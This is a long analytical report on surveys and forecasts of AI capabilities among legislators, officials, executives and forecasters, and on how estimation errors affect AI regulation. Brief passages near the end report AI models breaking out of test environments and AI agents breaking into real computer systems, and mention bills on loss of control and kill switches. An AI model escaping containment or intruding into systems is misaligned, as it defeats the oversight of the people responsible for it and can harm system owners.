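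Surveys in the US Congress have mostly been about politics. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports a survey in which 57% of aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules and 37% wanted only federal ones. HillFaith does not give the number of respondents. Congress has 12,000 aides in total, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% of respondents thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass in the current Congress. At state level, *How New Issues Become Polarized* uses answers from 129 legislators in 44 states to study how AI policy becomes a partisan issue.

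In a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group, 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, according to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026). That puts AI level with experts and web searches as a source. Those who ask a chatbot what AI can do may get an outdated answer, because a model's training data ends before its release.

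Survey evidence on Congress is scarce, so *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) tried to infer members' beliefs from their public statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched for what every member had said about AI, and GPT-4o scored how seriously each took AGI. *What Washington Says About AGI* concluded that awareness of AGI was not widespread and showed no obvious partisan split, but it warns that the method is subjective and noisy. Claude found no substantial quotes for 151 members, and a member who says nothing about AGI in public may still expect it soon.

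Legislators sometimes mention dates. In February 2026, a member of the House of Lords who had co-founded an association of small AI businesses told the chamber that most experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer was asking the government to help small AI firms win contracts. The dates fall within the range that LEAP's experts gave a few months later, but a listener would not have learned from them how wide that range is.

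### Public sector workers

In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries and found that 74% had used some form of AI at work. Workers often used it before their employers had planned for it. In the EU countries, 65% had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

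About 80% of generative AI users said it made them more productive. Esnaashari and colleagues had no measurements to compare these impressions with, and METR's first trial showed that such impressions can be far from measured times. Only 29% said AI had increased what their employers expected of them. One might expect a higher figure if the gains were large, though managers may not have noticed them.

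Most of these workers don't decide policy. A third worked in education and a fifth in healthcare, and 63% had frontline jobs. The nearest to decision makers are the roughly two in five who supervised others. Of these, 84% had used AI, compared with 68% of the rest. All respondents came from Prolific, whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than their colleagues, and they answered in English even in Poland and Spain. They answered in March 2025, so the models they had used were already old when the paper was published in 2026.

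### National security practitioners who gave dates

One survey asked people with government experience when they expected much more capable AI. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) questioned 111 practitioners and experts between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked in the US government, and the median length of service among all respondents was ten years. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and former senior directors of the National Security Council.

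Of the respondents, 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80% expected them by 2035. Most expected something like superintelligence about five years after that. Although these percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities, they differ greatly from the LEAP results, where the median expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

Some of the gap may come from definitions, since LEAP's is demanding and "AGI-like" could describe less capable systems. The choice of respondents probably matters too, since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey therefore can't show what a typical general or diplomat believes. Surveying a hundred people who follow AI closely instead of ten doesn't make the sample more typical, although the report's foreword suggests that the sample size guards against bias.

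Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the dates are close to professional forecasters' dates, citing the AI Futures Project's model and a Metaculus question. They take this as a sign that different groups can see the same leap in capability. But people who work on AI policy may well have read those forecasts, in which case they are partly repeating them. The Metaculus question is also about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than LEAP's.

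The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

Respondents disagreed widely about whether AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median probability was 33%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. An official who told a minister only "one in three" would hide that some respondents thought this unlikely while others thought it probable.

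Some answers bear more directly on what AI can do now. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. She said she hears much less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Ritika Verma, the survey's data lead, was surprised that only 10% rated AI's use for analysing threat content as a critical cyber risk, because models are very good at content analysis. The respondents may therefore overestimate AI's capabilities in biology and underestimate them in cybersecurity, although they were rating risk rather than capability. An official can think a model is very good at reading documents without considering that ability especially dangerous.

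Such surveys are rare partly because the people are hard to recruit. Bridget Williams, a co-author, said the Forecasting Research Institute, where she works, had found this group very difficult to reach. Apart from this survey, the clearest capability estimates from decision makers come from the German tax advisers, who judged what share of tasks software could already do.

### Executives in four countries

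Evidence on executives is much better, although it mainly covers their own firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The executives came from existing business panels run by the Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia.

| | Firms using some AI | Executives' own use, hours a week | Effect on jobs, past three years | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
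|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 78% | 1.7 | −0.09% | +2.3% |
| UK | 71% | 1.4 | −0.14% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 1.4 | +0.07% | +0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 1.5 | +0.32% | +0.9% |
| All four | 69% | 1.5 | About 0 | +1.4% |

More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment so far, and 89% said it had not affected productivity. Over the next three years, they expected AI to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% on average, with larger cuts in the UK (1.4%) and the US (1.2%). That would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs in the four countries. British firms that foresaw cuts expected to make about two-thirds of them by hiring fewer people.

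Use varies widely around the average of 1.5 hours a week. In a typical week, 28% of executives didn't use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Many executives have therefore seen few of AI's successes and failures first-hand. But use is growing quickly. In the UK, the average rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. Over the same period, the expected productivity gain rose from 1.5% to 1.9% and the expected job loss from 0.8% to 1.4%.

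Executives who report that AI has had no effect on productivity may still think it is capable. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee. If a firm's analysts now write reports in half the time but its sales per employee have not changed, its finance director should answer "no effect".

The averages also depend on how the researchers turned answers into numbers. Executives chose from five options, and the researchers counted a change of less than 5% as 2.5% and anything above 5% as 7.5%. An executive who expects AI to double sales per employee therefore counts the same as one who expects a gain of 6%. For productivity, 12% chose the top option. If those executives expected 20% on average, the overall forecast would be about 2.9% (1.4 + 0.12 × 12.5), twice the published 1.4%. The survey is therefore a better guide to how many executives expect a change than to how large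 a change they expect. Even over the next three years, 60% expected no effect on productivity and 63% expected none on employment.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are the right people to ask because they know their own firms, while nobody can foresee AI's effects everywhere. They show that the panels' forecasts of sales and employment a year ahead correlate with the actual results. In one panel, firms that expected 10 points more sales growth than others got about 5 points more. This is useful evidence, but finance directors are familiar with ordinary sales growth, and none of these executives has a record of forecasting what a new kind of AI will do to a firm in three years.

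### Executives and their employees

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) also put the questions about jobs and productivity to about 3,000 US employees. The employees expected AI to increase the number of jobs at their employers by 0.5% over three years, while US executives expected a fall of 1.2%. Employees expected productivity to rise by 0.9%, compared with the executives' 2.3%. The gap looks smaller in the paper's abstract because it compares the US employees with executives in all four countries.

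Zillman (2026) notes in *CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They’re hardly using it themselves* that the employees did not necessarily work at the same firms as the executives. The survey therefore can't show that any executive disagrees with their own staff. Researchers would have to sample both groups within each firm to find that out.

Nicholas Bloom, who co-wrote the study, says employees may be realistic while their bosses have fallen for the hype, or employees may not see the full picture. He leans towards the executives' view, and described one who had heard staff discuss how AI could help them work and wondered whether to get rid of the employee or reshape the whole division. Executives do have an advantage in forecasting jobs because they decide whom to hire, so their forecast is partly a statement of plans. But this doesn't give them special knowledge of how well AI does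 the work.

The data don't fully support Zillman's headline. Chief executives used AI more than other senior executives did, but they made up only 14% of respondents in the UK panel, while finance chiefs made up 64%. The article also compares the US executives' 1.7 hours a week with 1.8 for employees, but that six-minute difference is meaningless because the two figures were measured differently. Executives chose a range for their use of any AI in a typical week, while employees estimated the time they had spent using generative AI for their jobs in the previous week.

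### Two answers from the same finance chiefs

The CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, allows a rough check on what executives say about AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, used it and a smaller supplementary survey to question 734 finance executives in late 2025 and early 2026. The executives gave the change in output per worker that they attributed to AI. They also gave the changes in revenue and employment, from which the researchers calculated an implied figure:

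implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

For example, if AI raised a firm's revenue by 1% and cut its workforce by 0.5%, the implied gain would be 1.5%. On average, executives reported much larger gains than their other answers implied.

| Productivity gain from AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

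Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay. Staff may already work faster while the firm is still learning how to turn this into sales, and better quality may not have shown up in revenue yet. They note that the gains reported for 2025 closely match those implied for 2026 in all four sectors they studied. However, the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so it shows only that they expect the revenue to arrive.

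Executives may also overestimate the gains, as METR's developers did. Part of the gap could come from the answer options, which counted anything under 1% as roughly no change and 1% to 5% as 3%. A firm where output per worker rose by 1.2% and revenue by 0.8%, with no change in jobs, would have a reported gain of 3% and an implied gain of zero. The gap remained when the researchers repeated the analysis using the bottom and top of each range, but the repeated analysis still has the jump at 1%. Asking the same firms in 2027 how AI affected their 2026 revenue would help separate delay from overestimation.

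The median executive reported a gain of 3% for 2026, but the median implied gain was zero in both years, so at least half of the firms had no implied gain. The paper also gives median implied gains for 2026 of 1.6% at small firms and 2.4% at large ones, but these appear to be means, because the two medians can't both be above zero if the overall median is zero.

A few of the survey's questions come close to asking what AI can do. Baslandze and colleagues report in their appendix that, of the firms that had not invested in AI in 2025, 42% gave the technology's immaturity as a reason and 33% cited its uncertain capabilities, but only 7% said they were unimpressed by it. Finance chiefs also rated how helpful AI had been for 18 business tasks, from 0 (not helpful) through 1 (moderately helpful) to 2 (very helpful). The highest average was 0.95, for marketing and product development, and the lowest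 was 0.45, for mergers and acquisitions. These scores depend on which tools the firms had bought and how well they used them. The median small firm planned to spend only $12,500 on AI in 2026, so many of these executives were probably not judging the most capable systems available.

### Sponsored surveys

Polls that compare leaders with workers often find much wider gaps than the central banks' surveys do. Fortune (2026) reported a poll by the Milken Institute, a think tank, and the Harris Poll in which 68% of business leaders but only 27% of workers expected to be better off in five years. Fortune called the 41-point gap a measure of who is absorbing the risk of AI, but leaders might be more optimistic even without AI because they earn more and have more control over their careers. Respondents were also predicting their own futures, so a leader and a worker could fully agree about what AI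 will do to a company and still expect opposite results for themselves.

Some people who answer surveys as executives are not executives. Yotzov and colleagues cite research showing that impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-find groups. Suppose 30% of both real executives and staff say that AI saves them a day a week. If 40% of the supposed executives are impostors, and 80% of those impostors claim to save a day, the published figure for executives will be 50%, showing a 20-point gap with staff that doesn't exist. The Atlanta Fed and the Bank of England avoid most of this problem by phoning executives to confirm their position and not paying them to take part.

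Sponsors also influence what a survey counts. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI, estimated that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. The US Census Bureau's figure for businesses that December was 18%. Both figures could be right, because McKinsey's survey counts an organisation with a single use in one department, and the Census Bureau's sample includes many small businesses. But a consultancy has a reason to prefer a definition that makes clients without AI feel left behind. A software company benefits from a finding that leaders are convinced and staff need more training. A board member who sees such a figure should check the exact question and how respondents were recruited before worrying that their company is behind.

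### Who answers and what they think "AI" means

Non-response can distort even a well-run survey. Forty members of the Ohio legislature answered a poll in March 2026, and most of them used AI in their work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). The legislature has 132 seats. If "most" means at least 21, the poll shows only that at least 16% of all members use AI. The other 92 may be similar to those who replied, or they may have ignored the poll because AI doesn't interest them.

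About 24% of the CFO Survey's full panel answered the questions on AI, or 45% of those who had taken part at least once in the previous two years. If half of those who answered thought AI had helped their firm but only a quarter of the rest did, the share across the full panel would be 31%, not 50%. One advantage of the central banks' panels is that executives joined them to answer regular questions about sales and employment, so people with little interest in AI are more likely to be included than in a survey about AI.

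Survey answers about AI are hard to interpret because the term covers many different technologies. *Firm Data on AI* counted robotics, self-driving vehicles and image processing as AI, and only 41% of firms used language models to generate text. When Hatz and colleagues ran their first survey in spring 2022, many local officials may have pictured facial recognition or driverless cars. A year later, they were more likely to think of ChatGPT. Some of the shift in their answers may therefore reflect a change in what they understood "AI" to mean, rather than a new opinion about the same technology.

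## How well the forecasts have held up

The longest record of AI forecasts with known outcomes comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and other threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the forecasts.

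Four of those questions were about AI milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each question.

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
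| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If each row counts as a yes-or-no event, the specialists' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who misjudged that would probably have missed all four, so these misses are much weaker evidence than four unrelated ones would be.

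Across all 38 questions, neither group was clearly more accurate. The specialists' forecasts for climate technology were too optimistic, and more so than the superforecasters'. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tended to expect fast change in their own fields, which happened in AI but not in hydrogen.

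A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants. They were the tournament's closest equivalent to decision makers without specialist training, though most of the questions were not about AI. Individual forecasters also failed to beat simple predictions that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many questions favored these predictions because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Still, a minister given an expert's forecast could usefully compare it with a continuation of the current trend.

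The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran another test from 2021 to 2023 and got similar results for AI. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margin. Forecasts by Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

### Forecasts for a single year

People who follow AI closely made more accurate forecasts when they looked only a year ahead. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 responded. Most of those who worked in AI or studied it had done so for five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

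| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
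| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters overestimated how well AI would do at software repairs but underestimated its scores on Cybench, where some ignored the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that might look dangerous. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did.

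Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. A good one-year record is therefore weak evidence about whose long-term timeline is right. In the 2022 tournament, too, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to how much long-term danger they expected.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

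On September 8, 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem. It shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and another model then wrote a version that a computer could check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how much the agents relied on a basic strategy that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. In November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

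The survey closed about 27.5 months before the end of 2027. If the experts' 10% is spread over that time at a constant rate, the chance of a solution in the first year is

1 − 0.9<sup>12/27.5</sup> ≈ 4.5%

But the panel was forecasting more than a proof. Under Murphy and colleagues' rule, the answer is "No" unless there is a credible report from the Clay Institute. If people and AI worked together, a majority of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without it. The Clay Institute accepts a solution only if it was published at least two years earlier and mathematicians generally accept it.

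This rule strongly affected some forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who worked on LEAP, says he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of the two-year wait, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

On Mayland's reading, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "No", because two years after the Navier–Stokes proof is September 2028. An expert who said 10% would then get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even if they had thought a proof by 2027 nearly impossible. The Forecasting Research Institute might instead accept an earlier statement, since its rule requires a report that a solution has been found and does not mention the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) already described the problem as "apparently" settled, but the institute's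 *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), from December 4, defends an unhurried evaluation.

The 2030 forecast will be a better test. If that question resolves "Yes", the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. The rule can't explain all the low forecasts, because some panelists also argued that language models lacked the creativity for such problems. One specialist wrote that the current generation could find only new results that a top mathematician would find very easy. That may have been true of the 2025 models, but it poorly predicted what the 2026 models could do.

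The early proof is evidence that the panel underestimated AI, but it does not establish that the panel was poorly calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 4.5% chance should see about one in 22 of them happen. LEAP has asked dozens of questions, and people are most likely to look back at the ones with surprising answers.

Suppose an official had thought there was a 20% chance that the panel was far too pessimistic about AI in mathematics, and that if it was, the true chance of a solution within a year was 30%. The proof is then 6.7 times as likely if the panel was too pessimistic as if it was right (30 ÷ 4.5), so the official's belief that the panel was too pessimistic should rise from 20% to about 62%. The Riemann proof adds to this evidence, but less than an unrelated event would, because the same rapid improvement in AI mathematics probably explains both proofs.

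Even people with access to the model were surprised. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI tried the model on all six unsolved problems after hearing rumours of a rival's success, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." A quarter of the panel's experts had come much closer than the median forecast, giving at least a 50% chance by 2030.

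### Time horizons and FrontierMath

LEAP's forecasts for time horizons started to look too low while the panel was still answering the survey. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, as in METR's original trend. If the horizon doubled every 4.3 months, as METR's newer estimate has it, it would reach about 5.8 hours by then.

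On May 8, METR published its result of 3 hours 6 minutes for the preview of Claude Mythos. This exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was only 18 minutes short of the experts' median of 3.4 hours. Even at the slower rate, that gap would close in less than a month. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that abilities useful for AI research were improving rapidly. The experts' forecast and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours are therefore almost certainly too low.

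It is harder to tell how much too low the forecasts were. METR has added much longer tasks to its test, so a year-end figure may not be directly comparable with the one the panelists saw. METR's method also leaves out people's failed attempts at the tasks. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises time horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put the May result at about 4 to 4.6 hours.

Even skilled forecasters who followed AI closely made this kind of error. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest contest, predicted in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling by the end of the year would reach Cotra's median forecast. In March, Cotra wrote in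 Planned Obsolescence that these forecasts were much too conservative, but warned that the latest measurements were very noisy.

The gap between forecasts and results is easier to see on FrontierMath. In 2025, LEAP's median forecasts for the end of 2030 were scores of 75% among experts and 50% among the public on the benchmark's three easier tiers. Several panelists noted at the time that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on that tier, so it would almost certainly pass 75% on the easier ones, more than four years earlier than the experts' median forecast. Still, 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

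### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some predictions overestimated capability. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding reasonable arguments for very fast progress, such as a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month. Progress had sped up, with horizons doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but there was no large jump.

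*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about how AI might soon transform the world, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, and the best model's was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026. But the preview of Mythos reached three hours a few weeks later, so the forecast, which had looked wildly wrong in August 2025, turned out to be only months early.

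Most of the lab leaders' dated predictions are still open.

| Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025: with a team of mathematicians, Google DeepMind is close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem, perhaps within a year and a half. | OpenAI solved the problem in question about two months after that period ended. |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025: AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. | Not true yet, with about a year left. |
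| Sam Altman, January 2025: AGI will probably arrive during President Trump's second term. | Open until January 2029. |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. | Open until May 2030. |
| Elon Musk, December 2024: AI will almost certainly be more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. | Still open. |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025: AGI may arrive in five to ten years. | Open until 2035. |

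Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve the problem but nearly right about when. In June 2025, the Clay Institute's president said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. A lawmaker who had trusted the mathematician over Hassabis because Hassabis had a product to sell would have been badly misled. But this is only one good prediction, and Hassabis was talking about a project at his own company.

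A great deal would have to change within a year for Amodei's January prediction to come true, since even the newest models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. His warning about unemployment can't be scored the same way, because he said only that a rise "could" happen. Even if unemployment stays low until 2030, he can still say that the risk was real.

### Capability and effects at work

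These results might suggest that people have underestimated what AI can do but overestimated what it achieves at work. In METR's first trial, for example, outside experts predicted large time savings, but developers took longer with AI. The finance chiefs may have made a similar mistake when they reported larger productivity gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied.

But different people made these errors, about different models. The experts in METR's trial forecast the effects of tools from early 2025, while the large surprises in mathematics came in autumn 2026. To show that the same people underestimate capability and overestimate its effects, researchers would need one group to forecast both for the same models.

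AI Digest's forecasters did predict both, and their largest error was underestimating an economic effect, AI revenue. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated combined revenue rate of $4.7 billion, based in part on OpenAI's figures from August 2024. The true rate at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Had they expected the same growth from the correct figure, their median would have been about $22 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suggests that AI may be becoming useful faster than even people with short timelines predicted. Revenue is only indirect evidence of that, because it measures what customers pay for AI rather than what they gain from it, and firms can buy subscriptions before they know whether they save time.

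The forecasts that can already be checked are also unrepresentative. Researchers prefer questions with clear answers, so many of these forecasts concern mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as Newsroom America notes. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The forecasters' underestimates in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that they also underestimated AI's ability to advise a minister or run a department.

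The forecasts that could tell us more about accuracy have later deadlines. LEAP's forecasts of AI-assisted working hours are for 2030, and the central banks' surveys of executives include three-year forecasts of jobs and productivity due around the end of 2028. Researchers will then have their first large set of outcomes for scoring executives' own expectations. Legislators and officials have made hardly any forecasts precise enough to score.

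## How wrong estimates affect laws and regulation

Few legislators have made a numerical estimate of what AI will be able to do, but many have to cast votes that implicitly rely on one. A wrong estimate harms policy only when a better one would have led to a different vote, so a small error can do more harm than a large one.

### When an error changes a decision

Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is *pL*, so the safeguard is worth adopting when

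*p* > *C*/*L*

This ratio is the decision threshold, the probability above which it is worth acting. If *C* is $2 billion and *L* is $100 billion, the threshold is 2%. A legislator who puts the risk at 1% should vote against the safeguard, and one who puts it at 5% should vote for it. If 5% is right, the first legislator's four-point error costs the country $3 billion on average, because the country saves $2 billion but takes on an expected loss of $5 billion. A legislator who says 20% when the right figure is 60% is off by 40 points but still votes the right way, because both figures are above the threshold.

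Two legislators can also agree on the risk but vote differently. One who fears that the same safeguard would let China overtake the US might put *C* at $30 billion, which raises the threshold to 30%. Evidence that raised this legislator's estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% would not change their vote.

Real safeguards prevent only a share *e* of the loss, which raises the threshold to *C*/(*eL*). In this example, a safeguard that prevents a quarter of the loss has a threshold of 8%, so raising the estimate from 1% to 5% no longer changes the decision.

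The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, in which case the loss will come sooner or later unless the safeguard is in place. A year of research would settle the question, but if the danger is real, there is a 10% chance that the loss comes during that year. The expected cost of waiting, in billions, is

0.05 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.59

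Acting at once costs 2, so waiting is better, even though 5% is above the threshold. If the chance of a loss during the year were 50%, waiting would cost 2.55 and acting at once would be better. The two options cost the same when that chance is about 39%. Misjudging when a capability will arrive can therefore be as harmful as misjudging whether it will.

Waiting is also riskier when nobody can undo the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though companies may already have spent heavily to comply with it.

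### The evidence dilemma

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired that report, and more than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It is meant to help governments with what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about the risks is slow to appear. Governments may adopt ineffective or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence.

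Bengio and colleagues say that evidence about frontier AI arrives slowly, partly because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. They also note that major laws usually take years to draft and put into effect, while the best models improve from month to month. Their report makes no policy recommendations, leaving governments to decide how much evidence is enough to act on.

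The report's findings were soon out of date. It came out in February 2026, covered research from before December 2025, and estimated that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour. By May, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours. The report also concluded that existing systems could not escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. The models that broke out of test environments that summer fell well short of this, but a legislator who had read only the summary might not have expected them to break out at all.

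California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on the same problem in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on frontier AI safety. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written in response, recommends policies that generate evidence. Developers would publish information about their safety practices, outside researchers and whistleblowers would get legal protection, and companies would report harmful incidents to the government. These measures have a low *C* in the formula, so they can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. They also improve the estimate of *p* for the next decision.

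Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should not wait for harm to occur. They point out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They would accept simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence. The nuclear comparison is limited because there is no well-tested theory of what the next AI model will do, as there is for a bomb. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of testing AI as immature.

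Generating evidence can be expensive and produce less than expected. By one estimate, a US agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents. People often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines, even when the law requires it. One proposal for AI is therefore to start with a short, precise list of harms and extend it as reports come in.

### What errors in each direction cost

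Lawmakers who underestimate AI are likely to start regulating it too late. If time horizons keep doubling every 4.3 months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to models with horizons 48 times as long as those its drafters knew. Lawmakers who see little danger also have little reason to pay for monitoring, so they may never get the evidence that they are wrong. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people who never use AI stay wrong about it for the same reason.

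Lawmakers who overestimate AI can write rules for the wrong problem. A government that expects AI to run benefit offices without staff might write detailed rules for fully automatic decisions, while officials keep approving flawed AI drafts that the rules do not cover. Strict rules can also delay useful products. If a politician predicts a disaster that doesn't happen, colleagues may ignore the next warning. That would often be unfair, since a year without a disaster is very weak evidence against a 10% risk, but few voters or colleagues will work this out.

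The events of 2026 fit the claim about monitoring. Congress learned from the companies' voluntary disclosures that AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and no federal law gave officials a systematic way to find out about such incidents. But underestimating AI is only one of many reasons lawmakers can fail to set up monitoring. The harms of overestimating AI are harder to test in the US, where Congress has yet to pass a federal standard that could turn out to be too strict.

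### The bills before Congress

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Two Roll Call articles, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) and *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), describe the main ones.

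| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat): the FRONTIER Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks. The bill overrides state laws on AI development for three years. |
| Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI and assesses risks such as loss of control. |
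| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Powerful models must have a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns. |
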